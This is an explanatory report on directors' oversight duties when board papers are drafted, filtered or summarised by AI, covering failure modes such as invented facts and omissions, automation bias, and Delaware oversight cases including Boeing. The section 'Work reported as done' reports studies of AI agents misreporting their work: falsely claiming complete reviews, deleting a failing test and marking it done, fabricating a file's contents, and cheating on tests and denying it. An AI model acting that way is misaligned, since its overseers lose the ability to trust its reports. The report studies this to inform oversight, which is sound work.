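# Board oversight duties when management information is AI-generated

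## How does information reach a board, and where does AI come in?

Shareholders elect a board of directors to govern a company. The board appoints the chief executive, approves strategy, major spending and the annual accounts, and oversees the managers who run the business day to day. Directors oversee managers mostly by reading the reports they prepare, then questioning them at meetings. Since generative AI (software that writes text on request) came into general use in late 2022, managers have begun to draft some of those reports with it. Some organisations use automated systems to sort the incidents that the reports draw on, and many directors now ask a chatbot to summarise the finished reports.

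Company law makes directors responsible for overseeing the business but lets them rely on other people's work. Courts in Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, require directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports key risks to them, and then to monitor it. Judges developed that rule with human reporting lines in mind. How it applies to AI-generated reports matters a great deal at the companies that train the most capable AI models, where a model may help produce the evidence about its own safety.

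Most boards combine one or two executives, such as the chief executive, with a larger number of non-executive directors, usually called outside directors in the US. Executives work at the company full time, have staff, and can ask colleagues directly what happened. A non-executive often has another job or sits on other boards, and attends perhaps six to ten meetings a year. Boards are set up this way because people whose income doesn't depend on the chief executive find it easier to challenge or dismiss one. But non-executives therefore know less about the company. Jørgensen (2026) points out in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that boards have historically depended on managers to define the information that directors receive.

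Managers supply the board with figures, reports and summaries, known as management information. Before each meeting, directors receive a selection of it in a board pack, usually through a secure website. In *Effective board reporting*, Pantelides (2026) puts the average pack in 2025 at 220 pages, 27% longer than in 2019. Pantelides wrote this guidance for the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland and works for Board Intelligence, a firm that sells reporting software to boards. Reading 220 pages would take seven to 20 hours, but directors spend about four, or little more than a minute a page, according to a figure Pantelides admits is anecdotal. Board Intelligence's *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* gives a higher average of 294 pages, excluding committee papers, for businesses with a turnover above £500 million.

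### What directors owe the company

The duty of care requires directors to act with reasonable diligence, and above all to inform themselves before they decide. In Britain, section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires "reasonable care, skill and diligence". Delaware courts are more lenient and generally find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent.

The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own. The clearest breach is steering a contract to a business the director secretly owns. Delaware courts also consider directors disloyal if they knowingly ignore a duty, even if they gain nothing by it, so the courts treat failures of oversight as questions of loyalty.

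Directors owe both duties to the company, so the right to sue over a breach belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue. Directors seldom vote to sue themselves, but a shareholder can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. In Delaware, the shareholder must first ask the board to sue or persuade the court that asking would be futile, and many suits end at this stage.

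### From incident log to board pack

Little of the detail of an event may be left by the time it reaches a director, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company maintains lifts in offices and hospitals. In March a technician finds that a lift door on the fourth floor of a hospital opens while the lift is at the ground floor. The technician types two sentences into the incident log, picks "door fault" from a menu, and grades the fault "moderate" because nobody fell. Staff add 900 other entries that month.

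A regional safety manager reads the entries that technicians graded "serious" and looks at a count of the rest. There are eleven door faults, compared with the usual six. The manager mentions this to the risk team, which keeps the risk register, a table of serious risks to the company, each with an owner and a score for likelihood and impact. The register already has a line for "equipment failure at customer sites", where the team adds a note about doors without changing the score.

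Each quarter the risk team reduces the register's sixty lines to a dashboard, a single page listing the ten largest risks with a traffic-light colour and an arrow showing each one's trend. Equipment failure is amber, with a level arrow. The chief operating officer, who answers for the paper as its "executive sponsor", adds a sentence of commentary. The company secretary, who assembles the pack, fits the page into the standard template. A director then reads on page 143: "Equipment reliability: amber, stable. Door maintenance programme on schedule."

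Nobody in this story lied, and each person made a choice they could defend, but the director cannot learn from page 143 that a hospital door opened onto an empty shaft.

Some condensing is unavoidable, and boards ask for more of it. *Directors Want Less Volume, More Insight* (Morrison, 2026) reports that half of organisations have had feedback that their board materials are too long. Morrison, of the Society for Corporate Governance, an American association of company secretaries and in-house lawyers, describes secretaries as curators of information who help managers decide what directors need to know. At 71% of organisations, secretaries or their teams contribute directly to the papers. But one participant in Pantelides's roundtables belonged to a team that collects papers and puts them in the pack without reviewing them. The executive sponsor was responsible for checking them but generally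 had no time.

### Where AI enters

Drafting is the most visible use of AI. The chief operating officer of the lift company could paste the dashboard and some notes into ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot and ask for a page of commentary. In October 2025 Board Intelligence (2025) launched Report Writer, a specialised product that runs inside Microsoft Word and turns management documents or notes into a structured draft. In *AI Report Writer for board and management reporting*, the company claims time savings of 60%, against 20–30% for general tools. Practitioners also told Pantelides that AI helps them to condense a long report to fit the board's template and to spot gaps in a draft, and one suggested that it could fill in parts of a paper with performance figures straight from the company's data. Pantelides recommends that a person review every AI output before it reaches the board, and says that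 the executive who presents a paper is responsible for its content, however it was written.

Lower down, large organisations filter alerts because they generate more than their staff can read. For years, banks have run transaction-monitoring software that picks out payments with signs of money laundering, and security teams use alert-triage tools to rank possible cyberattacks. Older systems apply fixed rules; newer ones use machine learning or language models to estimate which alerts matter, merge duplicates and close those that look harmless. Such software could process the lift company's log, grade the entry about the hospital door and determine whether the regional manager hears about it.

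It is hard to establish how far companies have taken this in ordinary management reporting. The best evidence comes from Dotto (2026), *Equipping Governance Professionals to Lead AI Conversations*, which draws on 16 roundtables that the Chartered Governance Institute held with 61 practitioners between February and May 2026. Participants described systems that start workflows unprompted and "escalate or suppress information internally". Some organisations let AI carry out tasks alone when its confidence passes a set level, while others use it only for drafting and require human approval for everything. These are practitioners' impressions, with no named products or count of organisations, so they show that the practice exists but little about its extent.

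The lack of data is a problem because filtering is also the use of AI that a board can least easily detect. A director who doubts a paper can ask its author what it is based on, but when software closes an alert at the bottom of the reporting chain, there is no paper and nobody higher up knows there is anything to ask about.

Directors themselves use AI to summarise board papers. *Using AI on board papers* (Bolton, 2026) reports that Australian directors use Claude and Copilot to triage packs, work through financial information and draft questions, often before their boards have any policy on it. Some companies now supply an approved tool. Telstra, the Australian telecoms company, built a Board AI agent and required directors to complete training before using it. According to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 to acknowledge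 using an AI agent to support boardroom work, in April 2026. Its directors and executives reportedly use the agent to plan agendas and for analysis before meetings. Diligent, a large seller of board software, advertises an "AI Board Member" with the promise that "nothing was missed". The advertisement appears above an article by one of Diligent's own staff, *Boardroom AI use is rising faster than board oversight* (Schindlinger, 2026), on how limited the rules for such tools remain.

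A chatbot's summary can leave out or invent things, and the Australian Institute of Company Directors tells its members not to substitute one for their own reading. *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) reports that the Federal Court of Australia, in its 2026 judgment on the board of the casino operator Star Entertainment, objected to directors relying privately on such summaries without an agreed policy. A director who uses a summary still has the full pack and can turn to page 143, but may not think to, because a two-page summary of 220 pages would probably leave out an amber risk with a level arrow. The chatbot may also be summarising text that another chatbot drafted from incidents that a third system selected.

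### How common it is

Firms that sell software to boards ran or co-ran most of the surveys on these habits. Board members themselves answered three of them: OnBoard (2026), Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, and Lang, Lien and Timmermans (2026), *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*. Company secretaries and in-house lawyers answered Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) on behalf of their boards. Morrison's figures cover the people who put board packs together, and IT Brief UK reports on managers in general.

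| Source | Who answered | When | Who ran it | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnBoard | 531 board members, executives and staff | Closed June 1, 2026 | OnBoard, which sells board software | 92% of directors used AI for board work in the past six months; 54% of those users summarise board books, reports or documents |
| Corporate Board Member | 104 directors of US public companies | June 2026 | Corporate Board Member with the research arm of Diligent | 82% used generative AI for board work in the past six months; about 30% summarised board materials |
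| Lang and colleagues | 777 Norwegian board members | January–February 2026 | Norwegian School of Economics with Orgbrain, which sells board software | 73% use AI in board work, if only as an experiment; 40% of users pre-read or summarise papers with it |
| Deloitte | 92 public companies | March–April 2026 | Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance | 71% did not know whether their directors had used AI for meetings in the past six months |
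| Morrison | Members of the Society for Corporate Governance | Published June 2026 | The Society with Board Intelligence | 10% of organisations use AI to prepare, compile, distribute or document board materials; 46% are exploring it |
| IT Brief UK | More than 500 US and UK business leaders | 2026 | General Assembly and EZRA, which sell training and coaching | 68% use AI to summarise documents |

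The directors' answers differ less than they appear to, because OnBoard and the Norwegian survey give the share of AI users who summarise with it, while the American survey gives the share of all directors. As a share of all directors, OnBoard's figure is about half and the Norwegian figure is about 29%, close to the 30% among American public-company directors. OnBoard also asked the broadest question, which covered any report or document.

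Even 30% is probably too high for directors in general. Lang and colleagues recruited through Orgbrain's customers, directors' associations and LinkedIn, and 57% of their respondents use AI every day. They call their own results an upper bound. OnBoard's report ends by promoting its own secure AI product, so the company benefits from finding heavy use under few rules. The upward trend is more credible than the level of use. OnBoard's figure for directors rose from 69% in 2025 to 92%, and Corporate Board Member's rose from 66% in September 2025 to 82% nine months later.

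Most of the secretaries and lawyers who answered Deloitte's survey did not know how their companies' directors were using AI, and 47% of the public companies do not expressly support AI in board work. Directors may not know much about their colleagues' use either. In the Corporate Board Member survey, 49% had heard of board members using public AI tools for board work, but 96% knew of no case in which board materials had been entered into an unapproved tool.

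Morrison's 10% probably understates how much AI is used for drafting, because it covers only what organisations say they have adopted, and a manager can write a paper with ChatGPT without telling anyone. One of Pantelides's participants asked, "How do you know whether somebody has used AI?" The finding that 68% of business leaders summarise documents with AI suggests that unreported use may be common, though most of those documents will never reach a board.

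None of these surveys measures how many companies let software decide which incidents to escalate. The closest figure is Diligent's finding that 13% of directors use generative AI for real-time risk monitoring, but that describes directors' own work, not how companies sort incidents internally.

In the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland's *Governance professionals fear AI risks in board reporting*, a 2025 survey of more than 600 practitioners, 74% were worried about the accuracy of AI-generated content in corporate reporting. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, 35% of American public-company directors put overreliance on AI outputs among their top three AI concerns. Yet only 8% of the public companies in Deloitte's survey have any stated expectation that directors will review AI output or check it for accuracy.

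## How do AI-produced reports go wrong?

AI tools produce some board papers that contain false statements and others that mislead even though every sentence is true. People who worry about AI in board reporting tend to focus on the first kind. To illustrate both, suppose the lift company's managers now draft with a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and software sorts the incident log before anyone reads it. Researchers have done little testing on real board papers, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, science, news and software.

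### Invented facts

An AI-generated safety report might state that independent inspectors examined the door controllers in February and found no defects, when no such inspection took place. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for statements that the source material doesn't support. Language models can make this error because they write by predicting plausible text, and safety reports often mention inspections.

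*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten errors to look for in AI summaries of financial texts, including facts attached to the wrong company and a missing "not". *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test built on American companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, identifies another error, invented trends across several periods. An invented trend such as "Door faults fell for the third quarter running" would pass for ordinary commentary.

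One of the largest tests of AI accuracy covers news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions, and journalists graded 2,709 answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found a significant problem in 45% of them. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, and 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy. Newer models have made these figures out of date. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in its first round of testing to 37% in this one. The assistants also had to find their own sources on the web, whereas a manager preparing a report usually gives the model the documents.

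Invented statements can be rare when the model has the source documents. Clinicians in a 2026 evaluation by Kahl and colleagues found five unsupported statements in 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts (cited in Lin, Welch and colleagues, *OmitEHR*, 2026).

Even rare fabrications can get past a large organisation, as Deloitte's Australian arm found in 2025. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired it for about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the 237-page report in July. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that it cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a constitutional lawyer at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book, whose title was well outside Crawford's field, and it turned out not to exist. Rudge went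 on to find about 20 errors, including references to other non-existent works and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

Rudge alerted the press. Deloitte checked the report and confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong. In early October the department posted a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, though it did not say that AI had caused the errors. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations with such a flawed basis.

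Each of these errors involved something a reader could look up, such as a title or a quotation, but neither the firm that wrote the report nor the department that paid for it caught them before publication. An outsider who happened to know the field found them, and outsiders don't read confidential board packs.

### Omission

An AI-produced report can be accurate and still leave out a serious incident. For example, the sentence "Technicians logged 901 incidents in March, most of them minor" is true, but it doesn't mention that one of those incidents was a hospital door opening onto an empty shaft.

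The clinicians who found five inventions in those 147 chart summaries also found 46 omissions. The balance between the two varies. When Williams and colleagues tested GPT-4 on emergency department summaries in 2025, 47% of the summaries left out something important and 42% contained a hallucination. To look for omissions more systematically, Lin and colleagues trained a detector on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's notes doctors would have put in their own summaries. For a new patient, the detector picks the 100 sentences most likely to matter, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers each one.

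They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 stays and showed two doctors the detector's ten strongest candidates for each. At least one of the doctors confirmed an average of 5.6 important omissions per summary. Counting an omission that only one doctor confirmed is a generous standard, and the model dates from 2025. But the doctors judged only ten candidates per stay, so the summaries may have had other, unchecked gaps.

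Omission is the hardest failure for a reader to detect. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that missing information leaves no passage to inspect. If page 143 has ten sentences, a director can ask for the evidence behind each one. To find an omission, the director would have to read 901 log entries, decide which of them the board needed, and look for each on the page, and directors don't have the log. Asking whether the sentence about the 901 incidents is correct doesn't help much either, because it is correct. Only a director who already suspected a problem with hospital doors would ask about one.

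A company could try to train a similar detector on years of board packs written by its managers. The detector would learn the managers' habits as well as their judgement, including what they usually left out.

### Lost caveats

AI-produced reports can leave out qualifications that were in the source. For example, an engineer writes that a new sensor "may have reduced door faults at the nine sites tested so far", but the board reads that "the new sensor reduces door faults".

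In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a summary as too broad if, for example, it turned a result about the patients in a trial into a claim about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 did this in 26–73% of cases, while summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how broad their claims were. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse.

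Developers have since replaced all ten models. The best evidence on later ones comes from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which had models rewrite sentences and used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge which version sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the average opinion of 129 people better than a typical individual's did. When rewriting a scientific finding as news, GPT-5.4 changed the level of certainty in 46% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. Gemini made the finding sound more certain half the time and Claude about a third of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in only 15% of cases and more often made findings sound less certain.

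News stories tend to be written more boldly than board papers, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a board paper. When models worked on whole academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims, and raised it at least three times as often as they lowered it. On radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2–5% of the claims.

Board information can also go through several AI rewrites between a manager's draft and a director's chatbot summary. Belem and colleagues simulated such a chain by having models paraphrase their own output five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the distortion came in the first round. Instructing the models to preserve meaning and certainty removed most of the bias towards greater confidence,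 but they still altered about 40% of the sentences, making some more certain and others less.

### Wrong emphasis

An AI-produced report can mislead through emphasis even when nothing in it is false or missing. For example, a report might include the sentence "The customer app passed 40,000 downloads this quarter, and the team continues to monitor door faults, which rose to eleven." The reader comes away thinking about the app rather than the rise in door faults.

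*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries written by people with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material ranging from news to very long European legal texts. Readers who did not know which summaries came from people ranked the human one above any given model's 66–90% of the time. They rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the source, but those of GPT and Claude as slightly more fluent.

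The models followed the order of the source document more closely than the human writers, who rearranged the material and cut more of it. A good safety manager who found the hospital door at entry 614 would move it to the top. A summary that followed the order of the log would leave it in the middle, if it appeared at all.

Fact-checking does not catch misplaced emphasis. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes three audits which found that chatbots could get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement. A director who objects to the emphasis of a board paper cannot point to an error and can only offer a different opinion about what matters.

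### Filters that miss cases

"No serious door incidents this quarter." The sorting software treated the hospital entry as a duplicate of the other door faults and closed it.

When software wrongly closes an alert, the manager writing the board paper never sees the case, so someone could compare the paper with every document the manager used and find nothing wrong. The mistake shows up only if somebody samples the alerts that the software closed. When a filter handles thousands of alerts, even a low error rate can hide many cases.

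The medical work gives some idea of how well a language model decides what matters, which is what a filter has to do. Lin and colleagues also ran a version of their detector in which GPT-5-mini chose the important sentences from instructions alone, without training on doctors' past choices. That version found 3.3 confirmed omissions per summary, while the trained version found 5.6. Companies that let a general-purpose model sort their incidents from a written prompt are relying on the weaker method. GPT-5-mini is a small, older model, and a current one might do better, but companies often choose small models for high-volume work because they cost less.

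### Work reported as done

A board might read that "the safety team has reviewed all 214 door maintenance records and found no further faults." In fact, the team gave the job to an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, and the agent opened only 150 of the records.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens. They gave agents running on twelve models sets of files to review for tasks such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release or turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief. Every set was small enough for the model to take in at once. The instructions put no pressure on the agents and asked them to explain what they had covered. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

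Even on that lenient test, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the final report would have misled its reader. In about half of the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed the review was complete, and in roughly another quarter it did not mention the gap. The rate varied from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for the smallest GPT-5.6 model.

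The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects, agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%, and agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%. Readers of that last group's reports would at least know to check the files again.

The five scenarios were hard by design, so the figures do not describe ordinary office work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, an agent could not get a test to work, deleted it, and marked the test conversion complete. At that rate, a company that runs thousands of such sessions a month would have many false reports, most of them about matters too small to reach a board.

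In *DecepEval* (2026), agents misreported their work more often when the instructions pushed them to report success than when the wording was neutral. In one case study, the instructions warned of a penalty for honestly reporting that the code was still unfixed, and the agent overstated how much it had finished even though it understood the defect. A manager who types "write the update showing that we met the March deadline" applies the same sort of pressure, perhaps without noticing. Agents also misreport without such pressure. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), Guo and colleagues tested eleven agents with tools that failed or files that were missing. Agents hid failures, and one that could not download a file made up its contents and reported success.

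Asking the AI agent what happened is an unreliable check. In 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

The newest models do much better on a related test. The security start-up Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that satisfies a task's scoring without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, with five runs of each variant. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, lists cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Google's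 Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs.

Smyth and colleagues tested the previous generation of OpenAI and Anthropic models, so their rates may also be out of date. But Gray Swan counted cheating, and an agent can skip 64 maintenance records and call the review complete without cheating any scoring system. The range of Gray Swan's results is more useful to a board, because two companies could both tell directors they "use AI agents with human oversight" while one runs a model that cheats about 80 times as often as the other's.

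### How well do human reviewers catch the errors?

The usual remedy is to have a person check the output before it goes to the board, as Pantelides recommends. Psychologists have long studied how well people do this. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that announced events needing a response but missed a few. Students with the computer caught 59% of the events it missed, while students without it caught 97% of them using the same gauges. A regional manager whose software usually flags the serious incidents is in much the same position as the students with the computer.

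Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. A non-executive director who visits the company eight times a year is closer to the inexperienced radiologist, at least on technical matters such as lift doors.

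*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes the experiment closest to preparing a board paper. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group read interview notes and financial data, then advised a chief executive on which of the company's brands to invest in. The researchers chose a problem that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. About 84% of the consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those using GPT-4. A current model would probably solve that case, but the people who accepted a fluent wrong answer were professionals whose job is to question this kind of analysis.

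All three experiments tested mistakes that people could have seen from the material in front of them. Lost caveats are harder to notice. When people judged pairs of sentences for Belem and colleagues, they often disagreed about which version sounded more certain. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reviewer may compare the engineer's sentence with the board's and see no difference worth correcting.

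### What is new compared with human reports?

People leave things out and soften bad news too. In the original story, people alone reduced the hospital door to an amber light. Earlier studies cited by Belem and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate about 30% of scientific findings as they pass them on through the media.

People have mostly done better than AI where researchers have compared them directly. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of medical articles with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries, while the experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. Liu and colleagues found the same advantage for people when they tested much newer models. But the human writers in these studies were specialists with no stake in the results. A manager reporting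 on their own department has a bonus and a reputation to protect, and none of these experiments compared AI with such a manager. AI might well do better than the manager on some board papers.

The bigger change is that directors' questions may no longer uncover what a report softens or omits. A manager who softened a sentence usually knows the harsher version and may admit it when pressed, because managers can be fired for lying to the board. If an AI model left out a fact, the executive presenting the report may never have known it and can give a wrong answer in good faith.

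Directors also lose a clue when a model turns muddled notes into clear prose, because a muddled paper is a fair sign that its author did not understand the problem.

Managers soften their reports in different ways and for different reasons, so a director can often learn something by comparing the finance paper with the operations paper. If the managers all draft with the same model, their papers may share the same slant, so the director learns less from their agreement.

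## What does Delaware's duty of oversight require?

Delaware directors who never try to set up a system for reporting key risks to the board, or who knowingly ignore a clear warning, can be personally liable for the company's losses. Directors who try to set up such a system but do it badly are usually not liable.

American courts generally settle disputes between a company and its directors under the law of the state where the company is incorporated, wherever it does business. Most large American companies choose Delaware, so a Delaware ruling about an ice cream maker in Texas or a drug manufacturer in New Jersey affects boards across the country. Judges who specialise in company law decide these cases without a jury in the Court of Chancery, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

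### How the duty developed

Delaware once expected less of directors. In a 1963 case about price-fixing at the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers, the state's Supreme Court ruled that directors with no reason for suspicion did not have to set up a "corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing.

Chancellor William Allen, the head of the Court of Chancery, read that ruling much more narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company with about 7,000 employees, had paid doctors as consultants and researchers, and some of those doctors sent it patients. Federal law bans payments for referring patients covered by Medicare and Medicaid, which are public insurance programmes. Prosecutors alleged that Caremark had paid one Minneapolis doctor more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone it sold, and that he had done almost none of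 the consulting in his contract. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all.

Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, then agreed to settle in return for a new compliance committee and other reforms, but no money. To decide whether the settlement was fair, Allen had to estimate how strong the claim was.

He accepted that directors may trust employees to be honest unless they have grounds for suspicion. But he reasoned that a board cannot supervise a company without relevant and timely information, and that federal sentencing guidelines now gave companies with compliance programmes a chance of lower penalties. Directors therefore had to try in good faith to ensure that the company had a reporting system they considered adequate, one "reasonably designed" to give them and senior managers "timely, accurate information". They could decide how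 detailed the system should be.

Caremark's board had an ethics committee and an internal audit plan, and lawyers had advised it that the contracts were legal. Allen saw "a very low probability" that a court would find a breach, so he approved the settlement. He called oversight claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win with.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's duty in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. AmSouth, an Alabama banking group, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions to the government, according to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*, a case summary for law students. The court set out two kinds of claim. Shareholders can allege that directors utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls (a reporting-system claim), or that they had a system but consciously failed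 to monitor it (a red-flags claim). Both require shareholders to show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. AmSouth had policies on suspicious transactions, which its employees had not followed, and the suit failed.

Allen had discussed oversight as part of the duty of care. The *Stone* court placed it under the duty of loyalty because liability requires bad faith, and even gross negligence is not enough. A director who skims a safety report and misses the important line has been careless, but one who understands from it that the company is breaking the law and lets it continue has acted in bad faith. Directors rarely write down that they are ignoring their duties, so judges usually have to infer bad faith from what the board did and failed to do.

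Morris James' *Supreme Court Interprets The "Duty" To Act In Good Faith*, a law firm's commentary on *Stone*, concluded that a complaint without red flags had a good chance of failing. That was a fair forecast for more than a decade, until *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case involving an ice cream maker, revived the claim that directors had failed to set up a reporting system.

Blue Bell Creameries suffered a listeria outbreak in early 2015 that killed three people. It recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its staff, as Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* recounts. A shareholder sued, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, written procedures for customer complaints and an independent safety auditor, and executives reported regularly to the board on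 operations. The trial judge thought the shareholder's real complaint was that this system had worked badly, which is not a valid claim.

Chief Justice Leo Strine, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), reversed that decision because those controls belonged to management. The board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no process that required managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying reports before the deaths, but the board's minutes gave no sign that directors saw them. Blue Bell's compliance with some food regulations did not show that its directors monitored food safety themselves. Strine held that boards have wide discretion over the design of a reporting system but must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to have one.

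Strine described food safety as "mission critical" to Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. Judges have since applied the phrase to aircraft safety at Boeing and to compliance with drug regulations at a drug manufacturer. They expect boards to oversee such risks more rigorously, particularly where outside regulations govern them. Door safety would surely be mission critical at the lift company.

The phrase "mission critical" can mislead, because the duty covers more than a company's one or two most critical risks. In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (2025), a case about the drug manufacturer Teligent, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick pointed out that the rule Strine stated covers a company's "central compliance risks". Some of those, perhaps including a lift company's obligations under employment law, may not be mission critical.

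Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) argued that *Marchand* was not a major change in the law because it applied the existing test. In practice, though, the decision made a difference. Judges let several oversight claims proceed in the two years after it, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026).

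In 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster extended the duty of oversight from directors to officers, the senior executives who run the company, in a case against a former head of human resources at McDonald's. Laster reasoned that directors can receive timely information only if the executives below them have systems for collecting it. Officers must make a good-faith effort to set up such systems, and must deal with red flags or report them to someone more senior. The duty normally covers only an officer's own area, such as financial reporting for a chief financial officer. This could matter a good deal for AI-drafted board papers, because officers usually choose the software and approve the text.

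### Boeing before and after it had safety reports

In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Shareholders sued, and in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn had to decide whether the suit could proceed. As judges do at this stage, Zurn accepted the complaint's specific allegations as true, so the account below was not tested at trial.

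Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk but focused on finance and production. It never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, sent directors a monthly business summary and a dashboard on competitors, neither of which included safety information. Employees could take safety concerns to an internal review board, but it did not report to the directors. In the summer of 2018 an engineer at the factory that made the 737 MAX admitted to being "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". Neither that warning nor any other employee complaint about the plane reached the board.

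Muilenburg first wrote to the board about the Java Sea crash a week afterward, and told directors that the plane was safe. Their first call about the crash was optional. In November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about the software. Muilenburg told the board that the article was false, and the directors accepted his account. In February 2019, a few weeks before the second crash, they resolved to put off their own investigation until regulators had finished theirs.

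Zurn allowed both the reporting-system claim and the red-flags claim to proceed. On the reporting system, Boeing argued that directors had followed the plane's progress through certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and that their slide decks called safety an "enduring value". Zurn replied that they had followed certification in order to track production and revenue. On safety, they heard only what managers chose to tell them, and almost all of it was good news. On red flags, the crash was a warning that directors were bound to learn about with or without a reporting system.

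Zurn also found unusually direct evidence that directors knew they had fallen short. After the second crash, one director suggested by email that the board spend an entire meeting on quality. He reminded a colleague that every board meeting at Medtronic, a medical device company where both had served, opened with product safety. The colleague, then Boeing's lead director, later made two false claims to newspapers, that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and that it had considered grounding the plane.

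The case settled for a $237.5 million payment to Boeing and several reforms. Boeing created an independent Aerospace Safety Committee of the board, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and committed to regular safety reports.

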